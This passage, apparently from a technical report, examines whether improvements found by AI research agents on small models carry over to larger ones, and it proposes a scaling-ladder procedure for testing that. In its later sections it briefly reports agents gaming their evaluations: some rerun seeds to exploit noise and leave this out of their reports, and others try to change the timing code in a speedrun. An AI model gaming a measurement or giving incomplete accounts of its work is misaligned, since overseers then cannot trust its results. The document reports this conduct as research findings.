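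Most of that saving came from better learning, which meant the model needed less data. According to nanochat's leaderboard, the old record used 9.5 training tokens per parameter and the new one 8.7, which is 8.4 percent fewer. If the edits left the number of parameters unchanged, this alone would have cut the time to 1.85 hours, roughly three quarters of the saving. The other three minutes came from faster steps, which took about 2.7 percent less time per token, though that speedup may depend on the hardware.

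The better learning amounts to a compute multiplier of about 1.09. The model kept its quality, with a validation loss slightly lower than before (0.71808 against 0.71854 bits per byte). Karpathy thought he could probably have lowered the ratio to 8.6 tokens per parameter, which would make the multiplier 1.10.

Karpathy wrote that the changes "easily translated" to 24 layers, but the leaderboard gives only their combined result. The twenty edits together save 8.4 percent of the data, or about 0.4 percent each on average, and the total could be the same if fifteen of them helped and five had become slightly harmful. The leaderboard also has no multiplier for the same edits at 12 layers, so the record shows that the package still helps at 24 layers but not whether its gain shrank. Even that continued benefit was not guaranteed, because a batch size Karpathy had tuned at 12 layers had turned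 out to be too small at 26.

### ASI-ARCH: one search, three model sizes

ASI-ARCH is a much larger agent search with results at three sizes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. They used it to look for better forms of linear attention. The cost of ordinary attention grows with the square of the text length, whereas linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size. In DeltaNet, the baseline for the search, this memory is a matrix S that returns a value for a given key. For each new token, with key k and value v, DeltaNet looks up what S returns for k and corrects it:

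S ← S + β·(v − S·k)·kᵀ

If the memory returns 3 for a key of length 1, the new value is 5, and β is 0.5, the stored value becomes 4.

The agents tested 1,773 designs at about 20 million parameters, training each on 1 billion tokens. Each design's score gave equal weight to its loss, its test accuracy, and a language model's rating of its quality. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained about 150 of the 1,350 at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat DeltaNet, and then trained five at 1.3 billion.

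The baseline was probably easy to beat under those conditions, since 76 percent of the candidates beat it. One reason may be the peak learning rate of 0.0003, which is common for models with a billion parameters but probably too low for one with 20 million. Training the proxy at that rate favors designs that learn quickly at low rates, and retuning the baseline might remove their advantage.

At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists scored an average of 0.77 points higher than DeltaNet on the eight accuracy tests the search had used during development, and 0.29 points higher on six new ones. The smaller gain on the new tests suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the development tests. Only three of the five beat DeltaNet on both sets. The finalists' average lead over Mamba2, an existing human design, was 0.06 points on the development tests and 0.42 on the new ones.

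Three finalists have names that match results at the two smaller sizes, though one is spelled slightly differently. The table gives their improvements over DeltaNet. The scores are averages over the same seven tests at each size.

| Design | Loss reduction, 20 million | Loss reduction, 340 million | Score gain, 20 million | Score gain, 340 million | Score gain, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
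| ContentSharpRouter | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 0.15 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

All three gains persisted up to 1.3 billion parameters, but the score gains shrank by half or more between 340 million and 1.3 billion. Selection alone would produce some shrinkage, but training length also changed. The models trained on about 50 tokens per parameter at the smallest size, 3 at 340 million, and about 12 at 1.3 billion. At 3 tokens per parameter a model is still early in its training, so the 340-million test mostly favors designs that learn fast at the start and is a poor check on whether a gain would last through a full run.

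The comparison at 1.3 billion parameters also rests on one score per design, and a single test can move the average a lot. Gated DeltaNet, a refined version of the baseline, beat DeltaNet by 0.9 points on these seven tests at 340 million parameters but scored 0.9 points lower at 1.3 billion. Almost all of that deficit comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which Gated DeltaNet scored 54.0 percent and DeltaNet 60.6. If DeltaNet's BoolQ score was high by chance, the finalists' gains over it are larger than they appear.

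The smaller models give better evidence on ranking, because 100 of the 105 successful designs have results at both 20 million and 340 million parameters. The correlation between results at the two sizes is about 0.5 for loss reductions and about zero for test scores. The ten designs with the best test scores at 20 million parameters did no better than the average design at 340 million. Both correlations probably understate the real relationship, since the 100 designs had all passed both stages, which narrows the range of results. Sampling error also contributes, because each small model answered only 500 questions per test, so its average over seven tests has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Even so, the difference between the two correlations is a good reason to search on loss rather than accuracy when the proxy is this small.

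The finalists beat DeltaNet when trained on the same number of tokens, but they trained more slowly. In the 1.3-billion-parameter speed test, DeltaNet processed 5,063 tokens per second and the finalists processed 3,426 to 4,168, so DeltaNet could train on 21 to 48 percent more text in the same time. The finalists also used 42 to 99 percent more memory. Better code might close part of the gap, since the agents designed attention mechanisms but did not write optimized low-level code for them. The experiments do not show whether the finalists' 0.77-point advantage is more than DeltaNet would gain from the extra text.

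*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports identical scores for what appear to be the same models, but puts the final runs at 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. The smaller number is probably right, because the earlier paper lists 30,000 steps of 256 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, which comes to 15.7 billion. The larger one may come from the name of the 100-billion-token data sample. The difference matters because 100 billion tokens would be 77 per parameter, well past the compute-optimal ratio, while 15 billion is well short of it.

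Xu, Liu and colleagues also had the system distill general rules from its successful designs and apply them to three other architectures at 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA is the closest relative of DeltaNet and had the weakest baseline of the three. These gains are evidence that the rules are not specific to one architecture, but they don't show whether the rules help at larger sizes.

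### Reinforcement learning: from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters

ASI-Evolve, the successor to ASI-ARCH, also searched for reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a language model further after pretraining. The baseline was GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times, rewards correct answers, and makes answers more likely if they scored above the average for that question.

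The search ran for 300 rounds. Each candidate algorithm trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, and ten algorithms beat GRPO on six mathematics tests. Xu, Mi and colleagues then tried promising candidates on a 14-billion-parameter model for up to 300 steps and added tests in areas such as coding and finance. Three algorithms improved significantly on GRPO in every area.

The other seven did not necessarily fail, because an algorithm with a small real benefit could easily miss the requirement of a significant gain in every area. Xu, Mi and colleagues report mathematics results at 14 billion parameters for five algorithms. Three beat GRPO on all five tests, the fourth matched or beat it on every test, and the fifth was roughly level overall.

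The mathematics gains are also less certain than their size suggests. The best algorithm raised the score on the competition test AMC32 from 67.5 to 80 percent. All the published scores on that test are multiples of 2.5, which fits a test of 40 questions, so the gain would be five questions. A score of 70 percent on 40 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. The same algorithm gained 5 points on OlympiadBench and 3.6 on MATH500, and this agreement across tests is more convincing than the largest single gain. But the step from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters is small, and both models had already finished pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about a search that changes pretraining.

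### A data search with no small model

The third ASI-Evolve search, for ways to clean pretraining text, used a language model's ratings as its proxy instead of the performance of a small model. For each category of text, the agents wrote a cleaning strategy and applied it to 500 documents, and the language model rated 50 of the cleaned documents from 1 to 10. Xu, Mi and colleagues did not train any model on the cleaned text until the final test, when they trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each.

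The model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 for the uncleaned text and 42.42 for DCLM, the best of the other public datasets tested. The proxy therefore led to a large gain, but four tests (MMLU, CSQA, MedQA and MedMCQA) account for 88 percent of the improvement over the uncleaned text. The average gain on the other 14 was 0.6 points. The model trained on uncleaned text had scored close to chance on those four tests.

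A plausible explanation for the gain is that the cleaned text had helped the model learn, by this stage of training, to pick a lettered option, as these tests require. In that case, much of the advantage could disappear in a larger model that learns the format from either dataset. It is equally possible that both models had absorbed the relevant knowledge but only one could express it. Results at a second model size would help distinguish these explanations.

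### Ranking data recipes at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a ranking carries over to larger scale. The search starts from 90,000 instruction-and-answer examples and looks for the best sequence of filters to apply before fine-tuning. Language models summarize earlier results, propose changes and help choose which one to test. Each search fully evaluated only 15 recipes. One of the best recipes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model selects for varied wording, then for relevance to the target tests, then removes near-duplicates and takes a random sample.

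Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on seven of the selected datasets. The rankings at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.82, but with only seven datasets, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.97. The sample also included datasets from both strong and weak searches, and a wide spread in quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Wu and colleagues appropriately treat results on the small model as only an approximate signal of data quality.

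Choosing among the leading recipes is harder. Three separate searches on the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with scores of 42.23, 42.28 and 41.69. When Wu and colleagues reran a selected recipe with three new random samples, it averaged 41.61 with a standard deviation of 0.47. Differences of half a point between good recipes are therefore within the noise even on the small model.

### When the dataset changes with the model

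The three settings that reversed for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent between 5.8 million and 22 million parameters all control overfitting. The larger model's dataset, CIFAR-100, has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so the changes in model size and dataset both affected the risk of overfitting.

The agent's architectural choices were more consistent. At a fixed number of parameters, deeper networks beat wider ones in all four tests that Safdar and Saadeldin list, which covered both sizes. This fits the view that settings tied to overfitting transfer worst, though four tests are not many.

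In a final phase, the agent moved to ImageNet, while the network stayed at about 22 million parameters. Only two of 18 edits improved accuracy, compared with roughly a third in the earlier phases. The best network reached 77.91 percent, up from 77.65, but had 20 percent more parameters. The ImageNet runs started from a design that already contained the earlier improvements, so the lower success rate shows how few further useful edits the agent could find near that design. It does not mean that the earlier improvements stopped working.

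### Anthropic's test at production scale

Only one of these searches led to a test on a commercial model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from AI alignment, which is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. The score was the fraction of the performance gap that a method recovered:

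(student trained by the method − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 percent of the time, a method that brings the student to 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. But they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is partly a result of selecting for high scores.

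The researchers first tested whether two of the ideas worked on other data, allowing new hyperparameters but no changes to the method. The best idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker there.

For the production-scale test, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose one of the top-performing ideas, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiments. The method estimates when the weak teacher tends to be wrong and combines that estimate with the strong model's preferences to infer the correct label. They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness in chat. Their best configuration improved the score on the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within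 the noise.

They attribute this to the method's starting signal, because the base model's preferences between two answers were too weak to correct many labels. They think it more likely that they failed to draw out what the model knew than that the method has a fundamental limit, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B in a single token.

The idea failed to transfer, but the failure can't be attributed to model size alone, because the model, the data and the training system all changed together. Only one idea was tested, and its result was within the noise, which is also compatible with a small real gain. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude more broadly that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and data the agents worked with. If they are right, an idea can fail on a new dataset as easily as on a larger model.

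### Where the agents' ideas come from

The agents in these searches mostly recombined published methods. Xu, Liu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each component in all 1,773 ASI-ARCH designs. It attributed 51.7 percent of the components to the research literature, 38.2 percent to lessons from earlier experiments in the same search, and 10.1 percent to original ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, a smaller share came from original ideas (6.6 percent) and a larger share from earlier experiments (44.8 percent).

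The agents drew so much from the literature partly because the system was designed to supply it. The researchers had distilled about 100 papers on linear attention into some 150 short entries, and the system gave the agents the most relevant ones after each experiment. The successful designs relied heavily on gates and convolutions, both standard parts. FusionGatedFIRNet, for instance, sends information through local and long-range paths in parallel and gives each path its own learned gate.

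Access to papers also changes what an agent tries. Before Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could search the literature, 5 percent of its experiments changed the model's code and the rest adjusted settings. Afterwards, 76 percent changed code. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the agent selected and adapted published ideas rather than inventing new ones. Their workflow changed in other ways at the same time, so literature access may not explain the whole shift.

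Even ideas that look new can be close to old ones. One algorithm from the ASI-Evolve search compares each answer's reward with that of every other answer in its group, applies the function tanh to the differences, and averages the results. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets tanh(1) = 0.76 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. Subtracting the average reward instead gives 0.75 and −0.25. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the two formulas always agree up to a constant factor. The remaining difference from GRPO in this calculation is that GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group. The algorithm changed other parts of training too, so this comparison does not explain its gain.

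Relying on known methods should help improvements transfer, but it also limits how much a search can find. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points out that the deep contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun came from people. One of these, Muon, cut training time by 21 percent when it was added.

### Searches without a larger test

The most extensive public comparison of agents as optimizer researchers used a single model size. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 searches by 18 models, some lasting more than a week. The agents, which had no internet access, edited the optimizer and training schedule of a 124-million-parameter model, trying to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The baseline took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 and Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920, speedups of 1.21 and 1.13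 times over the baseline.

Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the agent trains the recipe eight times, with random seeds that it cannot change, and the average loss is below 3.27859. This threshold is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28, so a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 has about one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. This implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. The baseline, which the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps, needed 40 more steps to pass under this rule.

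The protection is weaker if an agent has already screened its edits on the same seeds. But in 42 searches, the agent found that repeating a run with the same seed changes the loss far less than switching seeds does, so comparing two recipes on one seed can reveal smaller differences without extra compute.

The same noise estimate shows why testing nanochat's 20 edits one by one at 24 layers would take a lot of compute. The loss varies by 0.0013, or 0.04 percent, from run to run. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, an edit that saves 0.4 percent of the data changes the loss by only about 0.02 percent. If the larger runs vary by the same fraction, making that change equal to two standard errors would take about 26 runs of each recipe, or 47 hours on eight processors for every edit.

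The eight-run rule addresses only noise, not whether a recipe would work in a larger model. Prime Intellect says it lacks strong conviction that methods from this kind of speedrun are inherently scalable or would be used in real training. It chose the task as a test of research ability because it gives fast feedback.

Several agents improved their results by limiting the size of the weights or updates, and others by keeping the learning rate high for longer. The limits seem more likely to transfer to larger models because they resemble Hyperball, which helped Muon keep its lead at 1.2 billion parameters. The best learning-rate schedule is known to depend on the length of the run. This is only a guess based on similar methods, since nobody has tested the agents' recipes at a larger size.

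Whether an edit helped also depended on the other edits in place. The strongest agents retested their earlier edits after each new one and removed those that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalization made them useless, and Opus 5 set a record by returning to a momentum setting it had tuned earlier under a different recipe. If adding one edit can make another useless at the same model size, a tenfold increase in size could plausibly do so too.

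Improving a component can also fail to improve training. Kimi K3 found new coefficients for Muon's approximation that brought the strengths much closer to 1, between 0.984 and 0.996 in the low-precision arithmetic used for training. Training with them gave a slightly worse loss, 3.2890 against 3.2868. This agrees with Moonshot's experience that a more accurate approximation did not produce better models.

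Other evaluations suggest that an agent's gain needs checking at the original size before a larger test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation, and Fable 5 stated that its repeats had no other purpose. In the final reports, Fable 5 gave this practice only a brief mention and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it none.

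Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training did better but still fell short of it. A good method can also appear to fail because an agent, or a person, implemented it badly.

Agents also try to manipulate the measurement itself. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, and all of them tried to change what the timing code measured. Fable beat the existing record, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. When those two started from an older record, they mostly adjusted schedule lengths and other hyperparameters, which are among the settings least likely to carry over to a longer run.

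Benchmark tasks for research agents may soon include tests on larger models. OpenRSI, a research community that builds such benchmarks, has previewed an optimizer-design task scored on six language models, from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. It has not published any agent results for the task. Training all six models once takes about 3,600 hours on H100 processors, and the largest model accounts for more than 80 percent of that time.

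### The cases compared

The table orders the searches by how directly they tested a change in model size. Those that ran no test at a larger scale come last.

| Search | Proxy | Trials | Larger test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | 12-layer language model | About 700 edits, about 20 kept | 24 layers | 8.4% less data; 2.02 hours cut to 1.80 | Published result covers all edits together |
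| ASI-ARCH (Xu, Liu and colleagues) | 20 million parameters | 1,773 designs | About 150 at 340 million; five at 1.3 billion | 105 beat DeltaNet; the five gained 0.77 points on development tests and 0.29 on new ones | Short runs at 340 million; finalists train more slowly |
| ASI-Evolve, reinforcement learning (Xu, Mi and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters | 300 rounds | 14 billion | Ten beat GRPO on the proxy; three improved in every area at 14 billion | Small mathematics tests; short step in size |
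| Data recipes (Wu and colleagues) | 1.5 billion parameters | 15 recipes per search | 7 billion | Rank correlation of 0.82 | Only seven recipes |
| Image classifier (Safdar and Saadeldin) | 5.8 million parameters | 67 edits at this size | 22 million | Three recipe choices reversed | Dataset changed too |
| Weak-to-strong training (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) | 4-billion-parameter student | 800 agent-hours | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 0.5 points, within the noise | One idea; data and training system changed too |
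| ASI-Evolve, data cleaning (Xu, Mi and colleagues) | Language model's ratings of cleaned documents | Several rounds per text category | 3 billion parameters | 3.96 points over uncleaned text | Four tests supply 88% of the gain; one model size |
| Optimizer speedrun (Prime Intellect) | 124 million parameters | 153 searches | None | Best speedup of 1.21 | Transfer unknown |
| New training method (Owen and Bye) | One fixed training task | 3,000 GPU-hours per agent | None | At most 15% of the human method's gain | One task; agents exploited noise |
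| *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* | Small image classifier | Several long agent runs | None | One agent set a record | Agents tried to change the measurement |

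## Designing a search that measures transfer

Most of the agent searches described above tested their winners on larger models only after the search had ended, or not at all. A search can instead test its best candidates on larger models as it runs, and decide which to keep by how each candidate's compute multiplier changes with scale. This requires a ladder of scales with fixed rules, a well-tuned baseline at each scale, and one larger scale held out from the search.

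### The procedure in order

1. Choose at least three rungs, spaced widely in compute, and write down the rules that turn one into the next. Keep the text, the context length and the ratio of tokens to parameters the same on every rung, and scale the learning rate, weight decay and batch size by fixed rules. Choose a held-out scale above the top rung, as close to the target scale as the budget allows.
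2. Retune the baseline on each rung before the search starts. Then repeat its best configuration with several seeds to measure how much identical runs vary.
3. Search on the lowest rung. Log the loss at a fixed number of tokens as well as any time-limited score, and keep the rejected candidates for later checks.
4. Rerun the best candidates on the lowest rung with new seeds, then promote them to the second rung.
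5. Estimate how each candidate's multiplier changes between rungs. Promote the candidates with the highest projected multipliers at the target scale, not the highest current ones.
6. Combine the finalists into one recipe and run it on every rung, because gains often overlap. Write down a prediction for the held-out scale, then train the recipe and the baseline there once.
7. Record each finding together with the range of scales at which it held.

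In many agent searches each edit builds on the last, so the candidates in the log are not independent. In that case, the experimenter can promote the accumulated recipe from several points in the log to a larger scale, along with versions that each leave out one doubtful edit.

### A budget for three rungs

At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a rung with 8 times the compute has about 2.8 times the parameters. A ladder whose runs use 1, 8 and 64 units of compute could have models with 50, 140 and 400 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, one unit is 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, or 12.5 minutes on a processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

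| Rung | Cost of one run | Candidates | Baseline runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 700 | 42 | 742 |
| Middle | 8 | 20 | 8 | 224 |
| Top | 64 | 4 | 2 | 384 |
| All | | | | 1,350 |

Testing all 700 candidates on the top rung would use 44,800 units of compute, 33 times as much. On one processor, that would take more than a year instead of 12 days.

A common rule for comparing k candidates with one baseline is to run the baseline about √k times, which is 26, 4 and 2 times here. That leaves 16 runs on the lowest rung and 4 on the middle one for retuning. This is enough only if the recipe is already mature. Lourie and colleagues found that a model with a few million parameters can need hundreds of trials.

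The table doesn't include retuning on the top rung. Halving and doubling the learning rate there for the baseline and all four finalists takes ten more runs, or 640 units. A held-out test of the recipe and the baseline, at 512 units and about 1.1 billion parameters each, takes another 1,024 units. The whole program then takes about 3,000 units, 7 percent of the compute needed to test everything on the top rung.

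Promoting 20 candidates instead of one also protects the search against luck. In the earlier example with 700 candidates, the winner's transferable gain averaged 1.8. The top 20 average about 1.3, but the best of them has a transferable gain of about 2.9, nearly as high as the best of all 700, which has 3.1. If the higher rungs measured transferable gain perfectly, the search would find that 2.9 candidate. Real rungs have noise and scale-specific effects, so the result will fall between 1.8 and 2.9.

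### Catching a gain that fades

A ladder has to filter out changes like the variant from the first worked example, whose multiplier falls from 1.50 at 1 unit to 1.22 at 8 and drops below 1 beyond 57. A rule that promotes anything still ahead of the baseline sends this variant to the top rung, where its true multiplier is 0.99. With one noisy run of each recipe, it would still beat the baseline there about 40 percent of the time.

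The trend in the variant's lead shows this earlier. The variant's reducible loss is 2.0 percent below the baseline's on the lowest rung and 1.0 percent below at 8 units. Suppose that the reducible loss of identical runs varies by 0.2 percent (0.002 when the loss is 1). The change in the lead depends on four runs, so its standard error is 0.2 × √4 = 0.4 percentage points. The lead shrinks by 1.04 points between these two rungs, which is 2.6 standard errors. Between rungs 57 times apart, it shrinks by 2.02 points, or about 5 standard errors.

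Four runs of each recipe on each of the two rungs 8 times apart would be equally precise and would take less compute, 36 units per recipe instead of 58. But they would show only that the lead shrinks as compute rises to 8 units. With the wider pair of rungs, the experimenter can measure whether the lead keeps shrinking instead of assuming that it does. Lourie and colleagues also expect a few well-separated sizes to be more informative than many nearby ones, and they keep the largest to check the fit.

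This calculation must not use the original search score, because selection has inflated it and would make even a constant multiplier appear to fall on the next rung. Rerunning all 20 on the lowest rung with new seeds removes this bias and takes only 20 units of compute.

The experimenter projects a multiplier by plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of compute and extending the straight line. For the fading variant, the line through the first two rungs gives 0.80 at 512 units. But a slope from four runs is noisy, and some candidates will have steep slopes by chance. If true slopes vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each measured slope has a standard error of 0.038, the best estimate of a true slope is about 63 percent of the measured one. Using this smaller slope raises the projection to 0.94, which is still too low to justify promoting the variant ahead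 of a rival with a steady 1.3.

Uneven baseline tuning can add error beyond seed noise. If the baseline is less well tuned on the lowest rung than on the others, every candidate's multiplier will seem to fall on the higher rungs. A decline shared by all 20 candidates is therefore a reason to check the baseline before concluding that the candidates scale poorly.

### One test at the held-out scale

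Writing down a prediction in advance makes the held-out run much more informative. With three rungs and the same noise, the line predicts a multiplier at 512 units with a standard error of about 9 percent, and the held-out runs add about 6 percent. A result between 1.2 and 1.85 would agree with the prediction for a candidate with a steady multiplier of 1.5, while the range for the fading variant would be 0.65 to 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so a single pair of runs can distinguish the two candidates. A line fitted to only the first two rungs would have more than twice the error.

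A held-out scale stops being held out once its result influences the search. If an experimenter tests ten recipes there in turn, and none is better than the baseline, the chance that at least one finishes two standard errors ahead is about 20 percent. After a failure, the experimenter can keep the final test fair by adding that scale to the ladder and choosing a new one to hold out.

The held-out run can differ from the ladder in tokens per parameter as well as size. If the target model will train on 100 tokens per parameter, a held-out run at 20 does not test the effect of longer training. However, changing the size and the ratio together makes a failure harder to explain, so it is useful to add a second pair of runs on a lower rung with the longer training.

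The record should show later readers what the evidence covers. A good entry might read: "Multiplier 1.31 at 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, 1.28 at 2.4 × 10^18 and 1.30 at 1.9 × 10^19; 1.26 at a held-out 1.5 × 10^20. All at 20 tokens per parameter, context length 2,048, baseline retuned on every rung, best of 700 candidates." Agents need such entries as much as people do. After three recipe choices reversed on a larger model and dataset, Safdar and Saadeldin proposed that agents recheck earlier decisions whenever they move to a new setting.

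### How well small runs predict large ones

The most extensive public evidence comes from choosing training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. It then measured how often small models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would give the 1-billion-parameter models a higher average score on ten question-answering tests. Ranking the collections using only the 150-million-parameter models was correct for about 80 percent of pairs and took about 2 percent of the compute used at 1 billion parameters. If scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.8.

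Magnusson and colleagues tried eight scaling-law methods, which extrapolate from several model sizes, and none made better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same compute. In principle, extrapolation has an advantage because it can predict that one collection will overtake another at larger sizes, which a single-size ranking cannot do. The fitted curves often crossed, but random variation made it hard to tell which crossings were real. The study's default method also fits seven numbers for each collection, three for the loss and four to convert the loss into a test score, which leaves a lot of room for error.

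This is a serious argument against spending compute on several rungs just to rank candidates. It is weaker against the trend estimate above, which compares each candidate with a shared baseline and needs only a level and a slope. It also concerns collections that differ widely in quality. A recipe search has to choose between edits that may each be worth less than 1 percent of compute, and a single small model would probably order fewer than 80 percent of pairs of such edits correctly.

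The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of method. Magnusson and colleagues predicted larger models' performance as well or better when they scored small models by the probability given to the correct answer instead of the share of questions answered correctly. On two coding tests, this raised the share of correct predictions from little better than chance to about 80 percent. A small model may never solve a coding problem, but the probability it gives to the solution can still rise. The change did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests.

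All DataDecide models of a given size shared the same settings, which may have affected the rankings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a well-known dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. With a model of 125 million parameters, the original won at one ordinary learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one that was also an ordinary choice.

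A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. One training step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

−η·g + (η²/2)·h

where g measures how well the step's direction suits the validation text and h how sharply the loss curves along it. Suppose dataset A has g = 1.0 and h = 4, and dataset B has g = 0.9 and h = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0089. At η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so the order reverses.

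Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the proxy with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 data recipes, tuning the larger models separately for each recipe. With standard learning rates on the proxies, the rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75. With rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for three proxy models.

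Training with a tiny learning rate is better suited to comparing data than other parts of a recipe. It keeps the model close to its starting point, where a better optimizer or a more stable architecture has little chance to help. The proof also covers only a simplified type of network, and the largest target model had 1 billion parameters. In architecture and optimizer searches, the proxy ranking should still predict results after tuning, because developers will tune the large model.

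### Choosing which small runs to buy

A search can find low losses on small models and still produce runs that are poor for predicting how loss changes with scale. *ScAn-Bench* tests search strategies without real training, using a statistical model of more than 1,000 past runs that predicts the loss for any settings within seconds. It compares four ways of choosing small runs, then extrapolates from those runs to 20 times the compute. CARBS, which concentrates on promising settings, found good configurations early. But its runs covered too narrow a range to predict the best model size for the larger budget, and random search eventually found lower losses. No combination of sampling and extrapolation methods was best for both language models and vision-language models. The benchmark can compare strategies but not individual edits, because the statistical model's typical error on language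 models is 0.27 in loss.

Language-model agents make a similar mistake when they have to choose their data on a limited budget. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent systems 30 sets of past experiments. The agents chose which results to see, and each result counted against the budget, usually by its training compute. They then wrote a formula to predict larger runs whose results they could not see. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average result. With all the data supplied, the systems' median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75. When the agents had to choose data within the budget, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57.

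Agents that bought all the results did about as well as agents that received them all, so the loss came from what the other agents left out rather than from buying step by step. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict the errors of vision models with different architectures. It bought eight results for each of four cheap architectures but only two small-scale results for each of 14 others, and assumed that all of them improved with data at the same rate. Its R² was −10.8, and those 14 architectures accounted for 96 percent of the error.

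Meng and colleagues also tested simple rules for buying experiments, using a fixed formula and 2 percent of the full cost. Buying the cheapest experiments in every group gave a median R² of −1.46, while spreading purchases across the price range of the same groups gave about zero. Both predictions are poor, but the second is much better. If each candidate in a search is a group, this suggests that testing 20 candidates at two distant scales is more informative about transfer than testing 200 at the cheapest scale. High spending was also unnecessary, since the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, typically spent 4 percent of the full cost.

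Training can improve an agent's choice of configurations for expensive experiments. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built an environment from more than a million GPU-hours of recorded experiments on architecture, pretraining settings, reinforcement learning settings and data mixtures. They trained small language models to read the best results from cheaper experiments and propose up to five configurations for a more expensive one. They measured regret, which is the performance gap between the agent's choice and the best known configuration, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst. Training lowered the average regret of a 4-billion-parameter agent from 0.247 to 0.035.

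In one example, an agent had to choose a learning rate for a model with 536 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Before the agent was trained, it picked the highest rate available, 0.0055, reasoning that more tokens call for a higher rate. After training, it noticed that the best rates for smaller models fell as the models grew, and picked 0.00195. The final result improved by 0.67 percent. Directly reusing the best small-scale configurations did worse than the trained agent.

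The environment only looks up recorded results, so the agents chose among listed settings and never wrote new code. They also depended on representative examples. When Guo and colleagues trained an agent only on experiments whose best setting was the worst one at the target, its choices got worse, but they improved once the training set included experiments without this reversal. Even so, the untrained model did worse when it optimized each experiment without results from experiments that used less compute (0.302 against 0.247). An agent that runs a ladder should therefore see every result in its log labeled with its scale, except results at the held-out scale.

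### Provoking large-model failures in small models

A candidate can have a steady multiplier on every rung and still make the final run diverge. Small models rarely show this danger at their best learning rate, but often do when the rate is too high. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At high rates, the small models reproduced two failures that other teams had met in much larger ones. In the first, attention scores grow until each token attends to only one other. In the second, the output layer's scores for tokens drift to extreme values, which happened even with 2.4 million parameters.

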